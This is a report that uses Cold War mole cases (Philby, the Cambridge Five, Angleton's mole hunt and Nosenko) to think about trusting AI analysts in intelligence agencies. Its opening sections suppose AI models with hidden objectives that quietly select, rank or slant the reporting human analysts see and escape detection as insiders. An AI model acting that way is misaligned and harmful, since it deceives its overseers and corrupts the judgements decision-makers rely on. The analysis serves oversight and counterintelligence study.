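# Spies inside intelligence agencies and what they show about trusting AI analysts

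## How an insider can corrupt what an agency knows

A mole is an intelligence officer who secretly works for another country's service. Some of the most damaging moles of the twentieth century held trusted posts for years before anyone identified them. Aldrich Ames of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits human sources abroad, sold its secrets to Moscow. Robert Hanssen did the same at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), whose work includes catching foreign spies in the United States. Ana Montes spied for Havana while she analysed Cuba for the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. In the 1930s, Soviet intelligence recruited a group of young Cambridge men who later worked in the British government and secret services. The best known is Kim Philby of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service.

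These spies all stole secrets, but they also left their agencies with false beliefs about foreign governments and about the agencies' own staff. That damage is harder to see than a missing file. How insiders cause it has become a practical question again because intelligence agencies now give AI models access to secret reporting and use them to help write analysis. Broadly defined, an insider is a person or AI system that has legitimate access from an organisation and could misuse it, so moles and models are both insiders. Whether they are alike in other ways depends on how the human cases worked, which in turn depends on how information moves through an agency.

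### From a source to a decision

Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's meetings, so they delegate both observing and interpreting to an intelligence service. A counterintelligence analyst using the pen name "Martin" describes this delegation in *AI and Expertise*, an article published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. In a plain-language briefing, the CIA divides the work into steps that include collecting information, processing it into a report, and analysing it.

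Suppose a colonel in a foreign defence ministry tells a CIA case officer, who recruits and meets sources, that his country's new missile has failed three tests and will not enter service for two years. The case officer writes down what the colonel said and how the colonel knew it, because it matters a good deal whether he read the test record himself or heard about it over lunch.

The account then goes to a reports officer, whose nearest present-day equivalent at the CIA is the collection management officer. CIA's *Collection Management Officer* (2019), a recruitment notice, gives that officer two conflicting duties, to make sure decision-makers get accurate and clear reporting and to protect the sources it came from. So the reports officer replaces the colonel's name and post with a description such as "a source with direct access who has reported reliably in the past". Everyone who handles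 the report after that knows the colonel only by this description.

An analyst reads the report alongside satellite photographs, intercepted calls and reports from other sources, and decides how much weight each deserves. She drafts a judgement that the missile will probably not be in service within two years. Colleagues and editors challenge the draft, and what survives becomes finished intelligence, the written judgements that analysts produce from raw reports for decision-makers. A minister deciding whether to pay for missile defences may read two sentences of it and has no practical way to trace them back to the colonel.

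An example with invented numbers shows how much the analyst's conclusion depends on the reports officer's one-line description. Suppose she starts with even odds that the missile is failing and has two sources, each of whom is right about such things four times in five. If they report independently and both say it is failing, each report multiplies the odds by four, bringing them to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the foreign service controls both sources and would have them report failure whatever the truth. The same two reports then justify only about 75 percent. If she knew that the foreign service controlled both, the reports would give her no evidence about the missile, and she would be back at even odds.

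The text of the two reports is identical in all three situations. The only difference is what somebody at headquarters knew or suspected about the sources, and whether he put it in the description. (CIA officers left such doubts out when they passed on reports from Soviet-controlled agents, some of which reached presidents.)

### Where the insider does his harm

A mole's simplest betrayal is to expose the source of the information, by giving the other side the source's name or enough detail to work it out. He seldom has to break into anything to do this. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists what some well-known insiders could see in their ordinary work: Hanssen had authorised access to counterintelligence data and to intelligence from human sources, and Montes to the identities of covert American agents.

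The enemy service can then arrest the colonel. The agency loses his reporting, but it eventually notices that he has stopped turning up. Several such losses close together suggest that someone betrayed the agents, although a broken code or a careless meeting could also explain them.

The enemy can instead leave the colonel in place and turn him into a controlled source (also called a double agent), who seems to report to one service while another decides what he says. He then passes on feed material, a mixture of true and false information. The true part has to be good enough to keep the agency's trust, so the enemy has to give up some information it would rather keep. This is the worse outcome for the agency's understanding of the world, because the meetings continue and the reports keep arriving. The minister reads a false sentence even though the analyst did her job honestly and the mole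 never went near her draft.

When an agency looks for the cause of its losses, an insider close to the search can also learn where it is heading and sometimes steer it away from himself. Philby headed the MI6 section that worked against Soviet intelligence and later served in Washington as MI6's chief link with the American services. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, points out that these posts let Philby see what his own service suspected, what its partners believed, and which doubts were starting to surface. Hanssen also worked in counterintelligence while he was spying. Without forging evidence, an officer in such a position can warn his handlers, delay acting on a file, or raise suspicion about a colleague with a casual remark.

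In this case, the agency is wrong about itself. Its officers may conclude that the leak was technical, that they have already closed it, or that the traitor is somebody else. A false alarm occurs when they treat an innocent person as a traitor, a genuine source as a fraud, or, with AI, a sound system as a treacherous one. The innocent party suffers for it while the mole goes on working.

Finally, the insider can shape the written judgement directly. To do this, he must be an analyst or someone who reviews analysts' drafts. He might leave out an awkward report, treat a strong source as a weak one, or write "possible" where the evidence supports "probable". Montes held such a position as a senior analyst on Cuba, though that does not prove that she distorted her conclusions.

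Most known spies gave away sources and documents, and few are known to have distorted their agency's judgements. This is probably partly because many worked in operations or counterintelligence, away from the analysts, and the services that paid or directed them wanted names and papers. Another reason may be that slanted analysis is hard to prove. A secret document found in Moscow shows that someone leaked it, but an honest colleague could have written the same slanted paragraph.

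Honest analysts also write misleading assessments. Graves gives the example of Israel's intelligence failure in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked. Israeli intelligence had reports of their preparations, but its officers firmly believed that Egypt would not go to war before it had achieved air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone, and they interpreted the reports in light of that belief. Graves can explain the failure without supposing there was a traitor. A wrong judgement is therefore weak evidence that an insider was at work. For the same reason, the small number of known cases is a minimum, since nobody can say how many deliberately slanted judgements passed as ordinary mistakes.

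### What agencies do about it

Counterintelligence means finding and stopping foreign spying, including spying by an agency's own staff. Agencies routinely use compartmentation, which limits each officer to the secrets their work requires, so that one traitor cannot give away everything. But it also means that the investigator, or the analyst weighing the colonel's report, may never see the one fact that would have exposed the deception.

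The polygraph records signs such as breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that lying affects them. Ames passed his tests while, as Graves notes, living far beyond his visible means.

After an agency finds a spy, it carries out a damage assessment, a review of what it lost and which reports and judgements it can no longer trust. For stolen papers, this can be something like an inventory. Feed material takes much more work, because someone has to trace each of the colonel's reports to every judgement that relied on it, and then to the later judgements that treated the earlier ones as settled.

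### The AI analyst

In this report, an AI analyst is an AI model that selects, summarises, ranks or drafts material on which intelligence judgements rest. It can affect a judgement without writing any of it. If a model picks forty of last night's thousand reports for the human analyst to read, in practice she will not read the other 960. If the colonel's report is among those, she will have no sign that it is missing.

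The CIA has said publicly that it wants to use AI at this stage. In a speech in Washington on 9 April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards" (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). (Tradecraft standards are the rules for how analysts should handle sources, uncertainty and alternative explanations.) He added that the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that he planned to have them on all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor describes that report as having no human involvement, while *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by SCSP,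 the think tank that hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted". The agency's later statements are more general. In June, CIA Director John Ratcliffe told an audience that "only people can decide which path to follow" (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). In September, Ellis spoke of AI cutting tasks from hundreds of hours to hours (Otto, *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*, 2026). The April description is more informative because it places AI both in the drafting of a judgement and in the review meant to catch bad drafts. If one model did both jobs, or two models with the same faults did, the review would be less reliable than it appears.

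Such a model can be called an insider without assuming that it has a motive. The American government's definition of insider threat, which Pistillo and colleagues quote from the National Insider Threat Task Force, covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". They interpret this definition as requiring only authorised access and actions that can damage national security. They also argue that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. The definition alone does not support so strong a claim, and they themselves caution that bad behaviour in an adversarial test does not mean a model will behave that way in use. Graves makes a more limited case for extending counterintelligence to AI.

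Misalignment is a gap between what an AI model pursues and what its developers or users intended. A hidden objective is an aim that a model pursues without telling its users, and it is the closest thing in AI to a mole's second employer. An AI analyst with neither problem can still mislead people by making an ordinary mistake, just as an honest reports officer can overrate the colonel.

The history of the moles can help with this only if it specifies how long detection took and what the agency wrongly believed in the meantime. The detection lag is the time between the start of a betrayal or unauthorised act and the moment the organisation identifies who did it. The lag continues after the agency learns there is a leak, since it can know for years that something is wrong while the guilty officer remains in his job, perhaps helping with the inquiry. To show what the agency wrongly believed,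 the history must cover which sources its officers took for genuine, whom they suspected, whom they cleared, and what they told their government as a result.

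## Kim Philby and the Cambridge spies

Arnold Deutsch, the Soviet recruiter in London, posed as a visiting researcher at University College London. *Inside Men* (1440 Review, 2023) reports that he recruited Kim Philby in June 1934 and that Philby recommended Donald Maclean and Guy Burgess, who joined in 1935 with instructions to pursue careers in diplomacy. Burgess then brought in the art historian Anthony Blunt and the civil servant John Cairncross, according to *Stalin's Englishman*, Lownie's doctoral thesis based on his biography of Burgess.

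Deutsch relied on a weakness in how Britain vetted its officials, which The Cipher Brief's *A Cold War Spy Dossier Revealed* explains. MI5, the domestic security service, checked each candidate against its own records and raised no objection if it found nothing, which officials called negative vetting. MI5 watched the Communist Party, so it would probably find nothing on a young communist who stayed away from the party.

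All five Cambridge spies got jobs in the British government. *How a poorly drafted telegram spelled the decline and fall* (Burnett, 2021) traces their posts, and The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* gives the dates of the later confessions.

| Spy | Recruitment | Posts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Philby | June 1934 | Special Operations Executive (wartime sabotage), MI6 | Under suspicion from 1951; partial confession and flight to Moscow, January 1963 |
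| Donald Maclean | 1935 | Foreign Office | Identified in spring 1951; fled 25 May 1951 |
| Guy Burgess | 1935 | MI6, Special Operations Executive, MI5, Foreign Office | Fled with Maclean |
| Anthony Blunt | 1930s, exact date unclear | MI5 during the war | Secret confession, 23 April 1964; public exposure, 1979 |
| John Cairncross | 1936 | Foreign Office, Treasury, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, MI6, Ministry of Supply | Under suspicion from 1951; secret confession, 16 February 1964 |

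None of them ever stood trial.

### The Volkov affair

Philby joined MI6 in 1940, with Burgess's help. He worked on counter-espionage, and by the end of the war he headed the section for anti-Soviet operations. Soon after he took that post, a Soviet officer in Istanbul offered to expose him. Hale reconstructs the episode in *Espionage, Double-Dealing and Mystery*.

On 27 August 1945 Konstantin Volkov, officially the Soviet vice-consul, wrote to his British counterpart, N. H. Page, to ask for a meeting. Page lost the letter and forgot about it. On 4 September Volkov turned up with his wife. He said that he was really the deputy chief of Soviet intelligence in Turkey and that he wanted to defect. Nine days later he came back and offered to name 314 Soviet agents in Turkey and 250 in Britain in return for asylum, new identities and £50,000. Two of the agents in Britain were Foreign Office diplomats,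 and another was "head of a section of the British counter-espionage in London".

Volkov also warned that Moscow had broken the British diplomatic code, and he asked the consulate to send his offer to London by courier. The consulate did so, which delayed it by days, though British officials kept using the code for everything else. Hale writes that the papers reached London on 9 September, but by Hale's own dates, Volkov had not yet set out his terms. An arrival on 19 September would fit the rest of the story.

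Stewart Menzies, the head of MI6, handed the papers to Philby. Philby later wrote that he "stared at the papers rather longer than necessary" while he composed himself. According to Soviet sources, he then urgently met his Soviet controller, Boris Krotov. He also persuaded Menzies to send him to Istanbul to interview Volkov.

Philby arrived between 26 and 28 September. In early October he and Page telephoned the Soviet consulate twice and asked for Volkov, without success. Soviet officers had sedated Volkov and his wife, carried them on stretchers to an aircraft and flown them to Moscow, where they were tortured and killed in the Lubyanka prison. According to Channel 4's *How MI6 failed to spot the mole in its ranks*, Philby delayed the trip on purpose to give Moscow time. Historians date the abduction anywhere from 24 September to 2 October. If the earlier dates are right, Philby's tip-off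 was enough and his slow journey made little difference.

Philby then wrote MI6's report on what had gone wrong. He suggested that Volkov had changed his mind, and Menzies accepted this. Another innocent explanation was that a member of the consulate had mentioned Volkov's name on a telephone line that the Russians were probably tapping. Philby left out a third theory, that somebody had tipped the Russians off, and recalled in his memoirs that it had "no solid evidence to support it".

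Hale points out that nobody responsible ever explained why the papers went to Philby, but it was probably because the letter was about Soviet intelligence, which his section handled. Menzies treated the letter as a lead about the Russians, although part of it was an accusation against his own staff. Volkov had described one of his spies as the head of a counter-espionage section in London, and there cannot have been many of those. Menzies could have written down their names and kept the letter away from all of them.

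Once Philby had the case, nobody else was in a position to catch him. MI6's station chief in Istanbul, Cyril Machray, could have moved the Volkovs to a safe house, but the British ambassador disliked spies and kept him out of the case until Philby arrived. Officials in London therefore had only Philby's account of the failure he had caused. They continued to believe that they had lost a defector through bad luck or careless use of the telephone, and Philby kept his job.

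### Venona and the flight of 1951

Philby went to Istanbul in February 1947 as MI6's station chief in Turkey. He planned operations against Soviet intelligence and betrayed them. In one of these operations, two young Georgians from Paris crossed the Soviet border. Border guards apparently shot one within minutes, and nobody heard from the other again. Hale thinks it extremely likely that Philby gave them away but has no clear evidence. Philby later admitted betraying the British and American attempt to overthrow Albania's communist government. Albanian forces caught and killed nearly all the infiltrators in that attempt.

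In September 1949 Philby moved to Washington as MI6's representative, with access to both American and British secrets. Coldspur's *Dick White's Devilish Plot*, on a blog about intelligence history, describes how his MI6 colleague Maurice Oldfield briefed him on a search already under way. The search was for someone with the Soviet code name HOMER, who had passed on confidential messages from the British embassy in Washington in 1944 and 1945 and who turned out to be Maclean.

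The lead came from Venona, a codebreaking programme that the US Army began on 1 February 1943, according to Benson's *The Venona Story*. Soviet clerks used a codebook to turn each message into groups of digits, then added random digits from a one-time pad that only the sender and receiver had. If each page of the pad is used for only one message, nobody without the pad can read that message. But the Soviet services reused some pages, which made it possible to break some of the messages, as Coldspur explains in *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*.

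Reusing a pad is so damaging because it lets an analyst cancel the pad out, as an invented example shows. Clerks add the pad's numbers to the code groups digit by digit and never carry. Adding 5907 from the pad turns the code group 4312 into 9219, and a group from another message, 7040, into 2947. An analyst who subtracts the second result from the first, digit by digit without borrowing, gets 7372, the same answer she would get from the original groups. Because this difference depends only on the two messages, she can begin to test guesses about common words and to rebuild the codebook.

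Philby told Moscow about Venona in 1949, but OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, notes that Moscow could do nothing to stop it. Most of the readable messages dated from the war, and the Americans already had copies, so a mole could report on the inquiry's progress but not change its evidence. By the spring of 1951, details of HOMER's life and movements had led investigators to Maclean.

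Philby was one of the few people in Washington who knew about the inquiry. Within a month of arriving, he told colleagues he doubted whether they should concentrate so heavily on junior staff and known communists. This was good advice, and it pointed towards diplomats like Maclean. Perhaps Philby wanted to look like a keen investigator, or assumed that the others would come to suspect diplomats anyway. Either way, his advice is poor evidence that he steered the search away from HOMER, though knowing about the inquiry did give him warning.

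From 23 April watchers followed Maclean around London and reported on him daily. On 16 May, Burnett writes, a badly drafted telegram led Philby to conclude wrongly that MI5 would question Maclean soon after 23 May. The Soviet station in London settled on Monday 28 May as the likely date for the questioning and planned to get him out before then. On 24 May officials met and proposed to question him between 18 and 25 June, while his wife was in hospital. The Foreign Secretary approved this on 25 May. MI5 sent the provisional date, 19 June, to Washington, but Philby learned it too late. Maclean and Burgess left England just before midnight on 25 May.

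Philby had made Burgess promise not to escape with Maclean, because Burgess had been living with him in Washington and their friendship was bound to draw attention. Until Burgess fled with Maclean, only Maclean had been under suspicion. Burnett thinks that the escape made all five useless as agents within a year, and that the telegram's missing context was to blame. London had withheld details from Washington for ordinary reasons, and a spy who had most of the information made a worse mistake than he would have made with all of it.

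### Why it took until 1963

London recalled Philby, and Dick White, who ran counter-intelligence at MI5, questioned him. Philby suggested that Burgess had alerted Maclean. Philby resigned from MI6 under pressure in July 1951. That December Helenus Milmo, a barrister and MI5 officer, tried to get him to confess. Philby had no answer to the questions in much of the 89-page transcript, but he admitted nothing.

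MI5, the CIA and the FBI thought Philby was guilty, but his old colleagues at MI6 did not. In 1955 the Foreign Secretary, Harold Macmillan, cleared him in the House of Commons, and Philby held a press conference to celebrate. ABC News' *Queen Elizabeth II wasn't told about Soviet spy in her palace* reports that he continued to work for MI6 despite the suspicion, while his public job was in journalism.

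The break in the case came in the early 1960s, when Flora Solomon, an old acquaintance angry about Philby's anti-Israeli articles, said that he had once tried to recruit her as a Soviet agent. In January 1963 MI6 sent Nicholas Elliott, one of Philby's closest friends, to confront him in Beirut and offer him immunity in exchange for a confession. Philby gave a partial confession and assured Elliott that he would not run, but soon afterwards he fled to the Soviet Union.

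The usual explanation for the delay is class. According to The Cipher Brief, MI6 officers could not believe that a man of Philby's education and clubs would betray his country. This helps explain why MI6 defended him when three other services thought him guilty on much the same evidence, and why the man who finally went to question him was a friend.

Class explains much less about why Philby escaped trial. In *Book Review*, a review of Antonia Senior's *Stalin's Apostles*, Fishwick reports the historian Richard Davenport-Hines's argument that the authorities could not reveal intercepted messages in court and that juries were reluctant to convict. If class had protected the others from trial, Cairncross should have been the one to go to prison, since his father was a Scottish ironmonger and he had none of Philby's connections. But when MI5 found his name in Maclean's office calendar and questioned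 him in 1951, he denied everything, and it could not prosecute him either. He too confessed in 1964 on a promise of immunity.

But a service does not need proof fit for a jury before it stops trusting somebody. The legal standard of proof can explain why Philby was never tried, but not why he was cleared in 1955 or why MI6 kept dealing with him when MI5 believed he was a Soviet agent. Fear of scandal was probably part of the reason. Lownie argues that officials played down the treachery partly to avoid a British version of Senator McCarthy's hunt for communists, and partly to protect co-operation with the Americans on intelligence and atomic energy. They had reason to worry about that co-operation. A senior MI6 officer told Lownie that after the 1951 defections American intelligence "simply clamped down and stopped giving us anything".

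### The files released in 2025

In January 2025 MI5 released about a hundred files to the National Archives, including 21 on Philby, 22 on Blunt and 22 on Cairncross. They contain the Milmo transcript, Philby's typed statement of 11 January 1963, and partial transcripts of his conversations with Elliott.

Philby told Elliott in passing that he had given the Russians information about Volkov. For the history of the Volkov case, this was his most valuable remark to Elliott. Earlier historians were already nearly certain that he had done so, but they relied on Soviet accounts and the lack of any better explanation.

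The rest of the confession needs careful handling. The written part covers only 1932 to 1940, and in conversation Philby claimed, without giving a meaningful reason, that he had stopped spying in 1946. That date was convenient because he could admit betraying Volkov in 1945 while leaving out Istanbul, Albania, Washington and the warning to Maclean.

Other documents fill in how close MI5 came. By the early 1950s it had identified all five as suspects, The Cipher Brief writes, but a later Soviet defector's information seemed to rule out Cairncross as the fifth man, and MI5 kept looking for somebody else. (The CIA's counterintelligence chief, James Angleton, who had been Philby's friend in Washington, went on a longer hunt of his own.)

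Lomas (2025), in *The beginning of the end for the Cambridge Five*, is unimpressed by the release. He points out that journalists had the main story right decades ago, that extracts from the Elliott recording were already public, and that the files do not settle how the five affected British policy. Coldspur's *Special Bulletin* argues that the release omits Philby's real personal file. Lomas is right that the outline of the story was already known, but a confession to the Volkov betrayal is better evidence than a well-founded guess, and the Milmo transcript makes the 1955 clearance harder to excuse.

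### Moscow's distrust of its own agents

British officials failed to suspect the five, while Soviet officials wrongly suspected them of working for Britain. At Moscow Centre, the headquarters of Soviet foreign intelligence, an officer called Elena Modrzhinskaya had to decide how far to trust their reports. By November 1942, Lownie writes, she had concluded that they were double agents and that British intelligence had planted Philby and Burgess among left-wing students before the Russians met them.

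She had reasons to disbelieve the five. They supplied so much good secret material that luck seemed an unlikely explanation. She also could not see how British intelligence would have let in men with communist pasts. And she knew the British were capable of such a deception because Blunt, one of the five, had accurately told Moscow about the Double Cross system, in which MI5 controlled German agents in Britain and used them to feed false reports to Berlin.

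Modrzhinskaya's best argument was that if the five were genuine, they should have been able to expose British agents in the Soviet Union or inside the Soviet embassy in London. They had not exposed a single valuable one. This is a sensible way to check a source if there are agents to expose, but there were none, because the Foreign Office had banned secret operations against an ally and the services were busy with Germany. She found this unbelievable, so when the five truthfully said there were no such agents, she took it as a sign of deceit.

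Communists had got into British intelligence because it relied on negative vetting. Deutsch had exploited this weakness, which was so simple that his own headquarters could not believe it.

Moscow ordered its London station to build a separate network of agents, and sent an eight-man surveillance team to catch the five meeting their supposed British controllers. None of the team spoke English, and all wore conspicuously Russian clothes. They found no such meetings and instead reported innocent visitors to the Soviet embassy as suspected MI5 provocateurs.

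Sources differ about when the distrust ended. Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross* says Moscow doubted most of the group's information until 1943, while an article in The New York Review of Books dates Modrzhinskaya's investigation to 1944 and says the Centre eventually cleared the five and promoted her to colonel. In practice, the distrust had ended by September 1945, when Soviet officers abducted one of their own soon after Philby's warning. But Hale mentions a group around Modrzhinskaya that continued to suspect Philby of really working for the British.

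While Moscow suspected the Cambridge spies, its distrust protected secrets that British security had failed to keep. Lownie writes that the more explosive the material was, the less likely Stalin and his circle were to believe it. Moscow also received more documents than it could process, and never translated much of what Burgess delivered.

### Whether the five distorted British judgements

The theft of documents is beyond dispute. Lownie, drawing on a book based on Soviet archives, says Burgess passed 4,604 documents to the Soviets between 1941 and 1945. He passed more than three hundred in about five weeks in late 1947, around a London meeting of foreign ministers on the future of Germany. According to Fishwick, Senior argues that such papers let Stalin exploit differences between Britain and America, and that the betrayals led to the torture and death of resistance fighters across eastern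 Europe.

The five may also have changed what the British government believed, since Burgess, Maclean and Cairncross all held posts in which officials draft advice. Historians have paid this possibility little attention. King's College London's *Berenice Burnett* describes her doctoral research as an attempt to establish how the five's advice influenced British foreign policy, because most studies measure the volume of papers that reached Moscow. Sheila Kerr, a historian whom Lownie quotes, made a similar complaint about work on Maclean and found the gap strange because Soviet doctrine rated influence above stealing secrets.

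The example most often given is China. Burgess joined the Foreign Office's Far Eastern Department in November 1948. A month later the Cabinet accepted a recommendation to seek working relations with the Chinese communists, and the diplomat Robert Cecil thought Burgess's arguments might have contributed. Lownie calls this an exaggeration, because Burgess had just arrived and was the department's most junior member. But later in the same thesis he writes that Burgess "helped shape British policy to recognise Communist China".

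The two statements can be reconciled up to a point. Britain did not formally recognise the new government until January 1950, so Burgess had a year to argue for recognition. But Lownie's evidence for that year mainly concerns documents that Burgess saw and could pass on. One was a CIA report, which he read in April 1949, arguing that Chinese communist promises to foreign businesses were a feint. Burgess was inclined to agree, though a spy trying to slant British opinion in the communists' favour might have been expected to dispute it. He might also have agreed in order to seem sound, so it is hard to judge an agent of influence by any one comment. Britain also had its own motives for recognition, including trade and Hong Kong, and many loyal officials favoured it.

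To show that Burgess distorted policy, a historian would need to find advice of his that departed from the evidence he had, then show that a superior relied on it and would otherwise have decided differently. Nobody seems to have done this for Burgess on China, or for Maclean on any subject. It may still be possible, because Foreign Office files often preserve successive drafts and officials' comments on them. For now the claim is plausible but unproven, and Lomas notes that there is no definitive assessment even of the wider damage.

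The clearest false judgement that any of the five is known to have given the British was about MI6 itself. In 1945 Philby told his chief that Volkov had probably lost his nerve. Philby left out the possibility of a leak, and his chief believed him. Historians have not yet found a similar paper on foreign policy by any of the five.

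## The mole hunts of the 1960s and 1970s and the innocent people they harmed

James Angleton, who ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974, made a mistake similar to Elena Modrzhinskaya's in wartime Moscow. Like her, he knew how Britain had used controlled German agents in the Double Cross system. He came to believe that nearly every Soviet officer who offered to help the CIA was under Moscow's control, and that Soviet moles inside the agency were there to protect the deception.

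### Angleton and Golitsyn

Angleton learned counterintelligence in wartime London, where he met Philby. British codebreakers were reading German messages, so they could tell whether Berlin believed the reports from controlled agents. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011) describes how Angleton applied this to the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. He thought the KGB must also have a way to check whether its deceptions were believed, and that moles in the CIA provided it. He therefore took a false source as a sign of a mole, and thought a mole explained how the KGB could run so many false sources.

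Angleton's belief in large-scale Soviet deception had real precedents. In the 1920s Soviet security officers controlled a supposed anti-Bolshevik movement, the Trust, which several Western services secretly supported. Polish communists ran a similar fraud on Britain and America until 1952. Philby visited the CIA 113 times while he was in Washington, and met Angleton on 22 of them. Royden thinks Philby's exposure in 1963 almost certainly affected Angleton deeply, but no record of Angleton's reaction survives, and he already believed in large-scale Soviet deception by then.

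Anatoliy Golitsyn, a mid-level KGB officer, defected in Helsinki in December 1961. He said that the KGB had a spy in the CIA called "Sasha", who had worked in Germany. He knew of no others, and at one point he ruled out any agent at the level of a country desk or higher. In August 1962 he told his debriefers that the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China was real. One of them wondered aloud whether the quarrel might be a trick, and Golitsyn soon adopted the idea as his own.

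His claims then grew. He told the CIA's director, John McCone, that the British prime minister Harold Wilson was a KGB agent. In October 1964 he named five CIA employees as moles and said there could be thirty. Angleton arranged for him to read the agency's personnel and operational files. Royden found that, except for Sasha, all the defector's leads to moles in the CIA came from those files and his general knowledge of KGB methods. Angleton also asked him to judge other defectors, and he found fault with all of them.

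### Yuri Nosenko

Yuri Nosenko, a KGB captain, approached the CIA in Geneva in June 1962. In return for about $250 to replace money he had lost, he gave information that identified William Vassall, a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty. He defected in January 1964, two months after the assassination of President Kennedy. The accused assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, had lived in the Soviet Union. Nosenko said that he had handled the KGB's case on Oswald and that the KGB had never recruited him. If Moscow had sent Nosenko to say this, it might have been hiding a link to the assassination.

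Angleton did not believe that a KGB officer would give away valuable secrets because he had got drunk and needed $300. He and Golitsyn also thought that a mole had betrayed Pyotr Popov, a CIA source whom the KGB arrested in 1959. They reasoned that the same mole would have reported Nosenko's visit to Geneva, and that the KGB would not have let Nosenko travel again unless it controlled him. Nosenko added to the suspicion by lying about his rank and some minor matters, although other apparent lies turned out to be translation errors.

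The CIA gave Nosenko his first polygraph test in April 1964. The examiner later said someone had told him in advance that Nosenko was a plant and that the aim was to break his story. Nosenko's questioners accused him of lying in every answer, but later reviewers of the charts found no sign of deception on several key questions. The CIA kept him in isolation for more than three years, and he was almost completely alone from August 1965 to October 1967.

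*Counterintelligence in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*, a chapter of an official history, calls Nosenko's detention "illegal imprisonment". MuckRock, a news site that obtains government records, reports that the CIA later gave Congress a rewritten account of the case that left out a plan to isolate Nosenko in conditions modeled on KGB prisons and a list of options that included killing him secretly.

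Leonard McCoy, a reports officer in the CIA's Soviet division, argued in 1965 that Nosenko was genuine. His chief rejected the paper, so McCoy went over his head to Richard Helms, who became the CIA's director in 1966. In October 1967 the Office of Security took over the case and ended Nosenko's solitary confinement. A year later it concluded that the KGB had not sent him, and the FBI separately reached the same conclusion. In 1976 the agency recalled John Hart from retirement to review the whole case. After six months' work by five specialists, he wrote in his report that the doubts were "of our own making".

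Tennent Bagley, who had been responsible for the case, never accepted this. In *Prepared Testimony of Mr. Tennent H. Bagley* (1978), he told a congressional committee that Hart had misled it. He still argued that the KGB had sent Nosenko in his book *Spy Wars*, which Goulden (2007) reviewed. The columnist David Ignatius, in a review excerpted on Robert Amsterdam's blog, thought Bagley had strong evidence that Nosenko could not have seen Oswald's file or been who he first claimed to be. Hart was not a detached judge either. Heuer writes in *Nosenko* that Nosenko's treatment as a prisoner incensed Hart, and that Angleton's dismissal had encouraged those who wanted to clear Nosenko completely.

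Nosenko was probably a genuine defector who lied about himself. Bagley's evidence may well show that Nosenko exaggerated his career, as defectors have reason to do, but that isn't enough to show that the KGB sent him. The Office of Security credited him with information on some 2,000 KGB officers and 300 KGB agents or contacts. Someone who believes the KGB sent him can dismiss Vassall as a spy whom Golitsyn had already endangered, but 300 agents or contacts is a lot to give away to support a cover story.

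### Why no evidence could change the theory

Other CIA officers later called Angleton's theory the Monster Plot. Hart thought its worst effect was to destroy the usual way of checking a source, which is to see whether independent sources agree. Angleton assumed the KGB controlled almost every Soviet source except Golitsyn, so hardly anybody was left who could prove him wrong. If a new defector vouched for Nosenko, Angleton concluded that the new defector was a plant too.

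Suspicion of Nosenko affected the CIA's ordinary recruitment work. He proposed that the agency recruit two old friends, Soviet diplomats Vladimir Suslov and Vasiliy Vakhrushev, who were serving in New York and Paris. The agency already had reliable, independent information that both might be open to an approach. But in July 1964 its Soviet division wrote that the other reports on Suslov supported "our suspicion that he is being offered to us".

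Even on the division's own assumptions, this was bad reasoning. Evidence should strengthen a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false. Suppose a genuine defector's tips would check out eight times in ten, and the KGB would make sure a false defector's tips checked out just as often. A tip that checked out should then leave an officer as suspicious as before, yet the division counted accurate tips against Nosenko. It also counted his weaknesses against him. A March 1964 memorandum treated his thin reporting on matters outside counterintelligence as grounds for doubt. An officer replied in an internal CIA protest that the claims were incorrect and that nobody had consulted the three people qualified to judge.

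Angleton also made the theory hard to examine. According to Hart, his staff never wrote a complete, documented report on the threat, and he shared facts selectively, usually by word of mouth. But parts of the theory could be tested. Soviet and Chinese troops fought each other on their border in 1969, which made it unlikely that the split between their countries was faked. If there were thirty moles in the CIA, a thorough search ought to have found some of them.

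### HONETOL

The CIA and FBI began that search together in November 1964. They called it HONETOL, apparently from the names of FBI director J. Edgar Hoover and Anatoliy Golitsyn. The FBI withdrew three months later and the CIA continued alone.

Accounts differ on how many people Angleton's mole hunt affected. CIA's *JFK Case*, a set of extracts from the agency's internal history, says that his staff secretly investigated more than forty serving officers. The Mary Ferrell Foundation's reference page *Cryptonym* counts fourteen whom they investigated closely, while Royden says that they reviewed the files of "scores". These figures may describe different degrees of scrutiny. According to Deseret News, the journalist David Wise put the number of careers damaged or destroyed at more than 120. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's count unless he included people who suffered without a formal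 investigation.

Peter Karlow lost his job before HONETOL formally began. Golitsyn thought Sasha's surname started with K and ended in "ski". He picked out Klibanski, Karlow's name at birth, from a list of employees with Slavic names. Karlow had also served in Germany. The FBI investigated him fully and concluded in 1963 that he was not Sasha, but the CIA pressed him to resign anyway.

Richard Kovich was a case officer who worked with Soviet sources. He handled one so well that Angleton sent him a congratulatory note and orchids, according to The New York Sun's *Richard Kovich, 79, CIA Mole Suspect Who Cleared Name*. The FBI found no basis for investigating him, but the suspicion that he was a mole stalled his career. Another suspect was the Moscow station chief who had copied secret KGB papers before the American embassy returned them to the Soviet government. Golitsyn and Angleton thought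 the papers were a KGB trick, but a later CIA review found that they were genuine and that the officer had therefore saved good intelligence.

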